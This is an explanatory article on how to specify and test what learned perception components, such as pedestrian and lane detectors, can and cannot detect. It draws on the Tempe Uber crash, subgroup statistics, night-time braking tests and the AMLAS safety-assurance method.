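# Stating what a learned system can and cannot detect: how to write the requirement and what it costs

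## Why a requirement to detect every case is hard to assure

A requirement states in writing what a system must do, so that somebody can later check whether it does. Many systems now have to recognise things such as pedestrians in front of a car, wildfires in a satellite image or strokes on a brain scan. They often do this with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The obvious requirements for such a component, such as "detect all pedestrians" or "detect 95% of all wildfires", are broad and hard to verify. Engineers can instead specify which cases the component must detect and at what rate, and which cases nobody should count on it to detect.

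### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she wheeled a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system and was testing it on public roads with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the fullest account of the crash.

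The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. The software first classified her as a vehicle. As laser measurements came in, it switched back and forth between "other" and "vehicle", then to "bicycle", to "other" and to "bicycle" again. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each switch erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software kept treating her as an object standing still or moving along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

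The software predicted an object's path partly from a goal it assigned to the object's class. It gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of driving along that lane, but gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report qualifies this, explaining that the software could predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed movement, provided it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

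Uber allowed the car to drive itself in Tempe only on mapped routes, off the highways, at 45 mph or less, and not in heavy rain, snowfall or lying snow. It could drive in any lighting. Engineers call such limits the operating conditions, or the operational design domain. The car was within all of them that night. None of them covered where people might cross the road, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had trained the operators for such encounters. The exclusion was in the prediction software, and none of the stated limits matched it.

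The NTSB found that the probable cause of the death was the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone streamed a television show. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk as one of the contributing causes, and the missing provision for jaywalkers is an example of a flaw those procedures failed to catch.

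### Detection rates, false alarms and safety cases

A covered case is a real case that the requirement obliges the component to detect, at a stated rate. An excluded case is a real case that carries no such obligation, even if the component sometimes detects it. The detection rate, also known as recall or sensitivity, is a fraction:

detection rate = real cases detected / (real cases detected + real cases missed)

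A detection rate is the share of real cases that the system detects, so whoever measures it needs some way other than the system itself to know about the cases it missed. The rate also depends on which real cases the tester counts. "95% of pedestrians" could mean 95% of pedestrians at crosswalks by day, or 95% of all the people the car passes in a year.

A false alarm is a report of something that is not there. If a requirement ignores false alarms, a detector can easily satisfy it by reporting constantly. False alarms also have consequences. Uber feared that they would make its car manoeuvre violently, so its engineers had the software hold back hard braking for one second after it recognised an emergency. In the Tempe crash, that second ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact.

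A developer has to defend all these figures in the safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A claim about all pedestrians needs evidence about all pedestrians, and the first difficulty is defining "pedestrian".

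### Why nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

Some requirements can be written directly as rules. For example, Uber's driving system could engage only on a mapped route, and an engineer can write that condition as a comparison between the car's position and a map, then test it. Nobody can write such a rule for "pedestrian", because it would have to state a condition on the more than six million numbers in a single high-definition video frame that holds exactly when a person is in view. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, treat "pedestrian" as inherently impossible to specify.

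Developers get round this by collecting labelled examples, which are pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each x is an image and each y is the label a person gave it. They assume that some unknown function f would assign the right label to every possible image, and training produces a function h that approximates f. The labels are the only evidence of what f is. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the US scientific advisory body, concludes that the data are the component's specification, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will get an answer between their labels.

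The labels are uncertain too. Herzberg was on foot with a bicycle at her side, and the people who label training images need a rule on whether that makes a pedestrian or a cyclist. Somebody also has to decide whether "fire" includes a controlled burn or a patch of smouldering ground. In an experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their second labels agreed with their first. Web pages are probably vaguer than people on a road, so that figure does not apply to road images, but the effect can be large in expert work too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model showed 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote. A detection rate of 95% therefore means little unless the requirement also specifies who decides the correct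 labels.

Hawkins and colleagues observe that developers often regard the requirements as already encoded in the data, which saves them from writing any. Relying on the data works worst for rare events, including most accidents, because a dataset may contain few or no examples of them. The usual compromise is a partial specification, in which the examples define "pedestrian" and the written requirement covers what people can state and check, such as distance, lighting, place and how much of the person is visible.

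### Three reasons for a miss

A sensor sometimes does not capture the case the system is required to detect. A person behind a parked van does not appear in a camera image, and a distant person in fog may appear as only a few ambiguous pixels. Training cannot recover information the sensor did not capture, so the requirement should state the limit in physical terms, such as distance, size or visibility. It should also name the sensor the limit applies to, because changing the sensor can change the limit.

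Sometimes the input contains the case, but a particular model cannot tell it from something else. The National Academies trace such errors to gaps in the training data, wrong labels, the tendency of learning methods to do worst on uncommon cases, and misleading correlations. One classifier of bears and dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Excluding all bears from that model's requirement would be far too broad, but excluding "bears with no snow behind them" would be closer to the actual fault. Such an exclusion applies to only one version of one model, so it should identify that version, and the developer should retest the excluded cases after every retraining.

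Sometimes nobody has tested a case, which is a gap in the engineers' knowledge rather than a cause of misses, since the component may detect the case well. The requirement should record that the developer makes no claim about the case yet, because there is no evidence for either calling it undetectable or including it in "all pedestrians". A test can then show whether it is a covered case or a known weakness.

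The difference matters because the remedy could be another sensor, better training, or an afternoon of track testing. The recordings from the Tempe crash allow a fairly confident diagnosis. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and told the NTSB that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. If that is right, the sensor data was sufficient to detect her, and the weakness was in the March 2018 software. Uber had changed several things by September, including how the software handled jaywalkers and the loss of tracking history, so the replay does not show how much each change contributed.

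### What a narrower requirement gains

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example that starts from the demand that a self-driving car obey all traffic signs, then considers only stop signs. It would use the performance of a careful human driver to set a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and the number of signs on those miles to set a tolerable chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system can miss a sign in one frame and still detect it in another. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how early it must detect the sign. The resulting requirement is to detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres. A separate requirement allows a false stop sign in less than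 1% of frames.

A tester can check those claims and see what the rest of the car must handle. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate just under 1% still allows a false stop-sign detection every three or four seconds. The braking software must therefore wait for frames to agree, and its designers can only know this if somebody has told them the rate. Uber's path prediction also depended on steady classification, because it discarded an object's history whenever the class changed. Its designers would have had a reason to keep that history if they had been warned in writing that the system might keep changing how it classified a person with a bicycle.

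The wording also determines what data and tests are needed. Paterson and colleagues list six features that could affect the detection of a stop sign: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage. With three or four levels each, these features make 1,728 combinations, and testing a hundred signs in each would take 172,800 signs. Excluding the heaviest of the four levels of fog would cut that number by a quarter. Listing the covered cases can also reveal a gap in the data before training begins. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from male patients. They argue that the developers should have had an explicit requirement for balance between the sexes, since the model was meant for both.

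### What it leaves in the world

Excluding fog from the requirement removes a quarter of the test programme, but the car will still come to stop signs in fog. The central difficulty with narrowing a requirement is that it makes the requirement easier to meet and prove without reducing the hazard it leaves out.

If Uber had written down its assumption and required the car to detect and anticipate pedestrians only at or near crosswalks, its engineers could have tested that requirement thoroughly, and the car might have passed. But the requirement would not have covered Herzberg, who was 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Arizona law forbade her to cross there, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but neither kept pedestrians off the road. On one day that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians along about 500 feet of the avenue, although a nearby event had probably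 raised the number.

A written exclusion can prompt somebody to ask what the fallback is for the excluded case. A fallback is another sensor, person or procedure that takes over where the component's coverage ends. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its driving system was active, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. A few months before the crash, Uber also reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB counted each decision as the loss of a layer of protection. When the crash happened in March 2018, the only fallback for a pedestrian the software misjudged was the operator, who was looking at her phone.

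### Where AMLAS places this step

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins, Paterson and their colleagues developed at the University of York, specifies when to rewrite the requirement. It has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The safety engineers for the whole system first identify the hazards and write system safety requirements. In the scoping stage, the developers allocate some of these requirements to the learned component, in terms that do not depend on any technology. In the requirements stage, they translate the allocated requirements into requirements on the model, with measurable performance and a stated range of conditions. The covered and excluded cases are chosen in these two stages, before anyone decides what data to collect.

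A requirement can change meaning when developers turn it into a measurable threshold. Paterson and colleagues express their stop-sign requirements as a single threshold, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines misses, false alarms and location errors, so a model could reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs within 80 metres. The developers must therefore show separately that the threshold is strict enough. In their guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single measure.

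In the first example of an allocated requirement in AMLAS, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing. This is only an illustration, and a real project would have other requirements too, but on its own it omits pedestrians who cross mid-block, as in the Tempe crash three years earlier. To handle such gaps, AMLAS requires developers to explain whether the model requirements fully express the component's safety requirements, and to refer anything left out to the engineers responsible for the whole system.

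That provision works only for omissions that somebody has noticed. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (the lead author of the AMLAS guidance) acknowledge that the method lacks detailed instructions for structuring a requirement on a learned component or judging whether it is good enough.

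## Finding the cases the system misses

Before engineers can exclude a case or find a fallback for it, they have to know that the component misses it. The search can start without any testing, by reviewing the physical limits of the sensor, the rules people followed when they labelled the data, and the gaps in the data itself. Next, the developers test the component separately on subgroups of cases. An independent team then chooses cases it expects to be hard, and once the system is in use, the developers study its failures. The later steps cost more, but they can reveal weaknesses that nobody would guess from the design. For example, some cars brake at night for a pedestrian in black but not for one in black with reflective strips.

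### The sensor, the labels and the data

Geometry sets some of the limits. Suppose a camera has 1,920 pixels across a field of view of 50 degrees, or about 38 pixels per degree. A person half a metre wide at a distance of 100 metres takes up 0.29 degrees, which is 11 pixels. At 200 metres, the same person takes up only five or six. An engineer can measure the smallest figure the model recognises, convert that size into a distance and compare it with the distance the car needs to stop.

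Limits of this kind are candidates for exclusion until a test confirms them. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes one such test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that insurers fund. The IIHS ran its standard daytime test in full darkness on eight small SUVs with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. The one car with only radar did about as well in the dark as by day, because radar doesn't need light, although it had been the worst of the eight by day. The other cars generally did worse in the dark. But two cars with only cameras matched three that had both cameras and radar, so the “weakness” could be predicted from a car's sensors, but its size could not.

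A rule in the labelling instructions can hide a class of cases from every later test. If the instructions tell people to skip any figure less than 30 pixels tall, the component could miss every distant pedestrian and the test would record no misses, because those pedestrians have no labels in the test set. A rule that a person wheeling a bicycle is a cyclist would leave people like Elaine Herzberg out of the pedestrian detection rate. A reviewer can check the instructions for minimum sizes, rules on partly hidden objects and "ignore" labels, then have someone relabel a sample without those rules and count the cases that reappear.

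To look for gaps in the data, engineers can list the conditions the component will meet and check that the data contain every pair of them. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, did this for a model that marks railway track in images. The data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the absence of fog could not lower the score. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the pixels the model marked and the correct ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. In a second experiment, artificial snow raised the share of stop signs that a model missed from 3.3% to 32.6%. Artificial weather may be harder or easier than the real kind, so these figures are a reason to collect real images of fog and snow, not detection rates for either.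 Sahu and Carlan also warn that a single image is enough to count a pair as covered, so the reviewer also needs the number of images for each pair.

Thinking of the missing label is harder. Sahu and Carlan point to a checklist method called CV-HAZOP, which combines each physical parameter of a scene with a guide word such as "more". Combining "light source intensity" with "more" suggests objects so bright that the camera overexposes them, which is similar to the case of a reflective strip lit by a car's headlights.

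### How an average hides a weak subgroup

An overall detection rate is a weighted average. Each subgroup contributes its own rate, multiplied by its share of all the cases:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + ...

A subgroup that makes up 3% of cases can therefore lower the overall rate by at most three percentage points, even if the component misses every one of those cases. The following invented figures describe a pedestrian detector that meets a 95% requirement.

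| Pedestrians | Number | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| At night, ordinary clothing | 270 | 258 | 96% |
| At night, reflective strips | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The detector is good in the dark but nearly useless for people in reflective strips. A tester who split these cases only into day and night would find a rate of 88% at night and might conclude that the detector is slightly weak in the dark. Training to raise the average detection rate makes the problem worse, because raising the daytime rate from 98% to 99% adds seven detections, while doubling the rate for people in reflective strips adds only six.

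The requirement should set a rate for each subgroup that matters, and the developers should choose the subgroups before they see the results. Distance, lighting, weather and clothing are natural choices for pedestrians. Skin tone is another, because some detectors work less well for some groups of people.

### How many tests a subgroup needs

Splitting the cases leaves fewer of them in each subgroup, which raises the question of how many are enough. Suppose a tester wants to show that the detection rate in one subgroup is at least 95%, and will accept the claim only if the component detects every one of n test cases. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of n detections in a row would be 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The tester wants that chance to be 5% or less, so that a component at or below the limit rarely passes by luck:

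0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The test needs 59 cases. Here, "95% confidence" means that a component whose true rate is below 95% has less than a 5% chance of passing.

The test is hard on good components too. One with a true rate of 99% gets through 59 cases without a miss only 55% of the time. Allowing one miss helps, but the test then has to be longer, because a component can now pass in two ways, with no miss or with exactly one:

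0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 93, and the component with a true rate of 99% now passes 76% of the time. The tester has to choose between the two rules before starting. A tester who plans for 59 cases, sees a miss and then continues to 93 has given the component a second chance, so the 5% no longer holds.

Both numbers hold only if the cases are independent and representative of the subgroup as the system will encounter it. At 30 frames a second, 59 frames of one pedestrian are about two seconds of video, which is much closer to one case than to 59. Fifty-nine runs at the same mannequin on the same track are good evidence of how the system responds to that mannequin, but weaker evidence of how it responds to people.

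The number of test cases also grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example had 1,728 combinations of conditions, so testing 59 signs in each would take 101,952 signs. With many subgroups, some weak ones will pass by luck. If 20 subgroups all have a true rate just under 95%, about one will pass the 59-case test. Most published tests of cars are far smaller. At the same confidence, five successes in five runs support only the claim that the success rate is at least 55%.

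### Automated searches for weak subgroups

In an ordinary subgroup test, people can check only the differences they have thought of. An automated search groups the test images without being told what to look for. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes a simple version that uses a method called Domino. A separate, general-purpose image model turns each image into a list of numbers that represent its content, and a standard statistical technique shortens the list. The program adds the probabilities that the tested model gave to its possible answers. It then sorts the images into clusters, so that the images in a cluster look alike and draw similar answers. For each image, it adds up the following product over all the clusters, and it adjusts the clusters to fit the whole set of images as well as possible:

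P(cluster) × P(image content | cluster) × P(model's answer | cluster)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much weight the model's answers get relative to the images' appearance. The program does not need correct labels to sort images into clusters, so it can also sort images from a system already in use. Someone still has to label part of each cluster to estimate its detection rate, and then look at the images to work out what they share.

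Later tools help with that last step. *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to describe what the images in a weak group have in common, and a person reviews the description. *GH-ESD* (2025) addresses the task of finding objects within an image, where a miss can depend on what is next to the object or where it is in the scene. It proposes explanations of this kind and tests each one statistically. The paper also provides a collection of real detector failures, marked by experts, for comparing search methods. Its authors believe this collection is the first for this kind of task.

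*CB-SLICE* (2026) looks for a model's weaknesses using concepts that people can name, such as the parts or colours of an object. It recovered weaknesses that researchers already knew about and found new ones. It also separates cases in which the model gets a concept wrong from cases in which it gets every concept right but their combination is rare. This helps whoever has to fix the model, because adding examples of the rare combination is an obvious remedy for the second problem but may do little for the first.

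Developers have to follow up a weak cluster, because it may be weak only by chance. Suppose a detector has a true detection rate of 95% everywhere, and a program sorts its test images into 100 clusters of 20. By chance alone, seven or eight of the clusters will show a rate of 85% or lower. The developers should therefore describe the suspected class in words, collect new examples of it and test those. The number of clusters also matters, because with too few, a weak class is hidden in a larger group. *CB-SLICE* notes that people often choose this number by rule of thumb.

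These searches also cannot find failures outside the images they receive, as *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out. No clustering of Sahu and Carlan's railway images would have produced a group of foggy ones. *FailureAtlas* avoids this limit for programs that generate pictures, because a tester can write any prompt and inspect the result. Someone testing cameras has to find real fog or simulate it.

### Hard cases from an independent team

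Developers tend to pick hard cases using the same assumptions that shaped their data. A separate team is more likely to try something the developers would have thought easy. Two IIHS researchers, Kidd and Spivey (2025), did this in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, using clothing that makes pedestrians easier for human drivers to see. They tested three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three braking systems used one or more forward cameras, and two also had radar.

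Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h at night while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side. Kidd and Spivey lit the crosswalk at 0, 10 or 20 lux (the US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20). They dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. That made 24 conditions with low beams, and they added two with high beams and black clothing. They did up to three runs in each condition, with fewer if a car had clearly failed or succeeded, and 167 runs in total.

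The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88%, and the Subaru in 2%, or one run. The table gives the reduction in speed before impact when the cars used low beams. A reduction of 100% means that the car avoided the mannequin.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | none without road lighting, some with it | 30%, 31% and 84% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
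| White | more than 40% with road lighting | 34% on average | 100% |
| Black with reflective jacket | none | 53%, 58% and 62% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | none | none | 100% in all runs but one |

The Subaru slowed by more than 80% even in its one collision, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade journal. The other two cars never slowed for the strips, no matter how bright the crosswalk was, although both slowed for plain black clothing under the same lights. Strips on the joints help human drivers because they trace the movements of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest the software may have registered separate segments instead of a whole human form.

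Kidd and Spivey tested only three cars and one mannequin, and attempted no statistical inference. They also put the strips on black cloth, whereas road workers wear them on fluorescent material. AAA, the US motoring club, tested the fluorescent kind on four other cars in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). By day it did no harm. At night the results differed between cars. The Chevrolet Malibu avoided the mannequin in one of five runs when it wore ordinary clothing and in three of five when it wore the high-visibility outfit, while the Honda Accord fell from two to none. These changes cancel out in the totals for all four cars, which were 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 with the outfit. The Accord braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothing and in none with the outfit. If the outfit made no difference, all three braking runs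 would involve ordinary clothing about 8% of the time by chance. That is weak evidence by itself, but the earlier results for the CR-V make it more convincing.

In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published tests of six more cars from six manufacturers. All six stopped for an adult in an ordinary warning vest. Almost all failed to stop for an adult in the standard reflective workwear of builders and rescue crews, or for a child with reflective clothing and a school bag, although every car had recognised a child in dark clothing. ADAC ran each car at the highest speed at which it could still avoid the mannequin without reflective clothing, so a short delay in recognition was enough to cause a collision. ADAC blames the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, from dpa-AFX, reported that ADAC's experts suspect reflective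 strips close to the ground confuse the systems. Low strips cannot fully explain the failures of every car, because the CR-V also failed to brake for a reflective jacket. Somebody writing an exclusion still needs the comparison between the vest and the workwear, because "pedestrians in reflective clothing" would exclude people for whom all six cars braked.

The weakness probably went unnoticed for so long because of how people tested these systems. Testing organisations around the world use mannequins that meet a fixed specification, which Kidd and Spivey think may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for that figure. Reflective clothing also seemed unlikely to be a hard case, since people wear it to be seen. An earlier hint came from a 2023 study by Charlebois and colleagues, which Kidd and Spivey cite for the idea that such clothing could distort the human form a camera system expects.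 In 2026 Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating body, widened the range of situations it tests but still does not vary the pedestrian's clothing, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*.

An independent team's results show which classes need a proper test, but they do not give a detection rate, because the team deliberately picked difficult cases. Once the developers have trained the model on those cases, the team has to find new ones.

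### Failures in use

Records from real use can reveal a weak subgroup that nobody included in a test. In the 2022 study, Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving vehicles with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Vehicles with the system had 27% fewer such crashes. For about 650 of the crashes, she also had details of the lighting and the road. In this group, the system reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial lighting, but she found no difference at night on unlit roads, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the vehicle was turning. There were so few crashes in each of these conditions that she could have missed a small benefit. The result was still clear enough for the IIHS to develop a night-time test, since three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

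The same data could not have revealed the problem with reflective clothing, because Cicchino's breakdown covered lighting, speed limits and turning but not what the pedestrian wore. Investigators should therefore record more about each failure than seems necessary at the time. They also need a source of failures other than the system's own log. For cars, this can be police reports or moments when the driver braked and the software did not. For a satellite that detects wildfires, it can be fire service records, which might show that the misses cluster in urban areas.

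### The model's actual operating domain

Most of the steps so far depend on people listing the conditions that might matter. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper by Ryan and McDermid for the SAFECOMP 2024 conference on computer safety, argues that engineers rely too heavily on such lists. People describe operating conditions by road, weather and time of day, while a learned component works on arrays of numbers and may group its inputs quite differently. One of the paper's examples is a picture of street art on a building, which a widely used detector labelled as a bus. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that the conditions people find hard, such as fog and rain, are the ones that are hard for the model.

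The proposal is for developers to use the human description to design the component, then examine the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. They pass any gaps between the description and that domain to the safety engineers, who look for a way to handle each one elsewhere in the system. The developers retrain the model only if a gap is dangerous and nobody can find a better remedy, partly because retraining can shift the actual domain and invalidate the safety analysis.

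The reflective strips are a good argument for Ryan and McDermid's view, since a list of conditions that are hard for human drivers would not have included them. But Ryan and McDermid offer no method of interrogation and no experiment, and they are unsure how feasible the idea is. The automated searches come closest to it so far, but they work from images that people have chosen. The results also have to be translated into human terms, because a safety engineer can act on "people in reflective workwear" but not on a region in a space of several hundred numbers. Ryan and McDermid count this translation among the main difficulties.

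### Classes that nobody has found

None of these methods can show that the list of missed classes is complete. They can't find a class that nobody has imagined, photographed or run into, and Sahu and Carlan accept that many inputs will remain untested however much data the developers add. A random sample can at least put an upper limit on how common the unlisted misses are. Suppose the developers collect 1,000 independent cases from real use, find the misses by some means other than the component, and see that every miss belongs to a listed class. By the same reasoning as in the 59-case test, they can say with 95% confidence that unlisted misses make up less than about 0.3% of all cases, or roughly 3 divided by the number of cases in the sample. For a fleet of cars that passes a million pedestrians, that still allows for nearly 3,000 unlisted misses. The limit applies only to the version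 of the model they tested and to the places and seasons they sampled.

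## Writing down what is covered and what is excluded

Once developers know which classes of cases the component misses, they have to state this in a requirement that other engineers can test and build on. The requirement must list the covered cases, with a detection rate for each class, and the excluded cases. It must also give the limitations of use, which are the conditions in which nobody may use or rely on the system, and specify what the system must do when it reaches the edge of those conditions.

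### From a list of misses to requirement text

The invented pedestrian detector in the previous section worked well by day and at night, except for people wearing reflective strips. Suppose that it has been tested only on pedestrians within 80 metres of the car, and never in fog. A requirement for it could read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Covered cases | By day, the component shall detect at least 96% of pedestrians within 80 metres. At night, it shall detect at least 92% of pedestrians within 80 metres who wear nothing reflective. |
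| Excluded cases | This requirement promises no detection of pedestrians in reflective clothing at night, or of any pedestrian beyond 80 metres. |
| Limitation of use | The driver shall not switch the system on when fog reduces visibility below 200 metres. |
| Behaviour at the boundary | If visibility falls below 200 metres while the system is on, the system shall warn the driver and slow the car until the driver takes over. The component shall report "no result", not "no pedestrian". |

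The rates in the text are lower than the 98% and 96% that the test measured, because the measured rates may be higher than the true rates by chance. With 14 misses in 700 cases and 12 in 270, the developers can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rates are at least about 97% and 93%.

Fog and reflective strips belong in different rows because a driver can see fog before switching the system on, but cannot know whether someone wearing reflective strips will step into the road ten minutes later. The only limitation of use that would keep the system away from such pedestrians is a ban on driving at night. If that is unacceptable, the strips remain an excluded case and the engineers have to find a fallback.

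The last row matters because the braking software will treat "no pedestrian" as a clear road, and because it affects which errors become more common. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, requires the pedestrian recognition component to reject input that does not resemble its training data, to prevent "ghost braking", or braking for no reason. But a rejected image may contain a real pedestrian, so the rule can also cause the system to miss people.

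### The word "visible"

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the requirements for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The car travels at 31 metres per second (about 70 mph) on a US highway, and a learned component finds the lane markings in the camera images. The paper begins with a conventionally worded requirement that the detector must pass on the detected lane positions "when lane markings are visible".

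They reject this wording because it doesn't include a rate or an error tolerance, or mention data. Nobody has specified who decides what is visible either, and adding a number would not fix that. Suppose the car drifts out of its lane and the log shows that the component found no markings. An engineer could conclude that the markings were not visible and that the component therefore met its requirement. If "visible" means that the system detected the markings, the component cannot fail the requirement. The phrase "detected lane positions" has the same problem, because a component that detects no lane positions has none to pass on.

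Words such as "recognisable", "clear" and "detectable" cause the same trouble. A requirement can avoid this by replacing them with conditions a tester can check with the component switched off. The lane study does this once, setting a minimum marking length of 30 centimetres so that debris and fragments of worn paint do not count. Shahbeigi and colleagues expect to adjust that figure after testing.

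### A structured wording

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose replacing the conventional sentence with a fixed order of elements. The right-hand column shows one way to fill them in for the lane detector.

| Element | What it specifies | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operating conditions that the requirement applies to | On a US highway, in dry and sunny weather, |
| Condition | The situation that triggers it | when the lane has a painted marking on each side, |
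| Metric | The quantity to measure | the error in the car's lateral position |
| Relation and criterion | The limit | shall not exceed 0.66 metres |
| Number of inputs | The period over which to judge | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
| Failure probability | How often the component may break the limit | with a probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, |
| Confidence | How certain this must be | at 95% confidence. |

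The number of inputs is the most useful addition for a camera system, because one bad frame is usually harmless but a hundred in a row may cause harm. Confidence is the least settled element. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how often the condition must hold and as the uncertainty about the requirement, and leave the details to later work. A writer should choose one meaning and state it. The illustration uses the statistical meaning, as in the 59-case test.

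### From 0.66 metres to a recall of 0.910

Shahbeigi and colleagues start with a requirement for the car as a whole, which must stay inside the safe drivable area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The lane is 3.7 metres wide and the car 1.8, so a centred car has 0.95 metres on each side. They allow the estimate of the car's position to be wrong by up to 0.66 metres. The error may exceed that for at most 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When the software loses the lane markings, it may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds, or 94 frames. That implies 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

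The next step is to work out how often a single frame may be wrong. Errors in successive frames are not independent, since a stretch of worn paint stays in view for a while. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore assume that the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and require the total over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If P is the chance of an error in the first frame, their result follows from this product:

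P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × ... × 1.05¹⁴²P < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

P < 0.027

That corresponds to an accuracy of at least 0.973. However, when P is 0.027, the factor in the product for the 76th frame is already above 1 and the factor for the last frame is about 28, so these factors cannot be probabilities. If each factor is capped at 1, the same model allows P to be up to 0.24.

The result also depends almost entirely on the assumed 1.05. If the frames were independent, P could be 0.86. If one error made all the following errors certain, P would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that a particular input can trigger a failure that is certain to persist, and conclude that developers must remove such failures because no rate can bound them. The time unit is also a problem, because an hour contains about 2,500 separate runs of 143 frames. A limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run would therefore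 allow about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, roughly 300 times what the perception requirement permits.

The final requirement, however, is an accuracy of only 0.889, which allows 11.1% of frames to be wrong instead of 2.7%. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the stricter figure against safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline validation results, but they give no calculation. The lower figure may still be safe, and it would satisfy the product with its factors capped at 1 if 1.05 is right. But a reviewer cannot tell how much of the difference each safeguard accounts for, or what accuracy would be needed if somebody later switched one off, as Uber did with the Volvo's own emergency braking.

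Shahbeigi and colleagues then set separate limits on missed and false markings. They return to the stricter limit of 0.027 on wrong frames. They also limit the share of frames without a detection to 0.798, because 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That calculation treats the frames as independent, although the earlier one assumed that errors build on each other. They explore the combinations that satisfy both limits and arrive at a recall (the detection rate) above 0.910 and a precision (the fraction of reported markings that are real) above 0.995.

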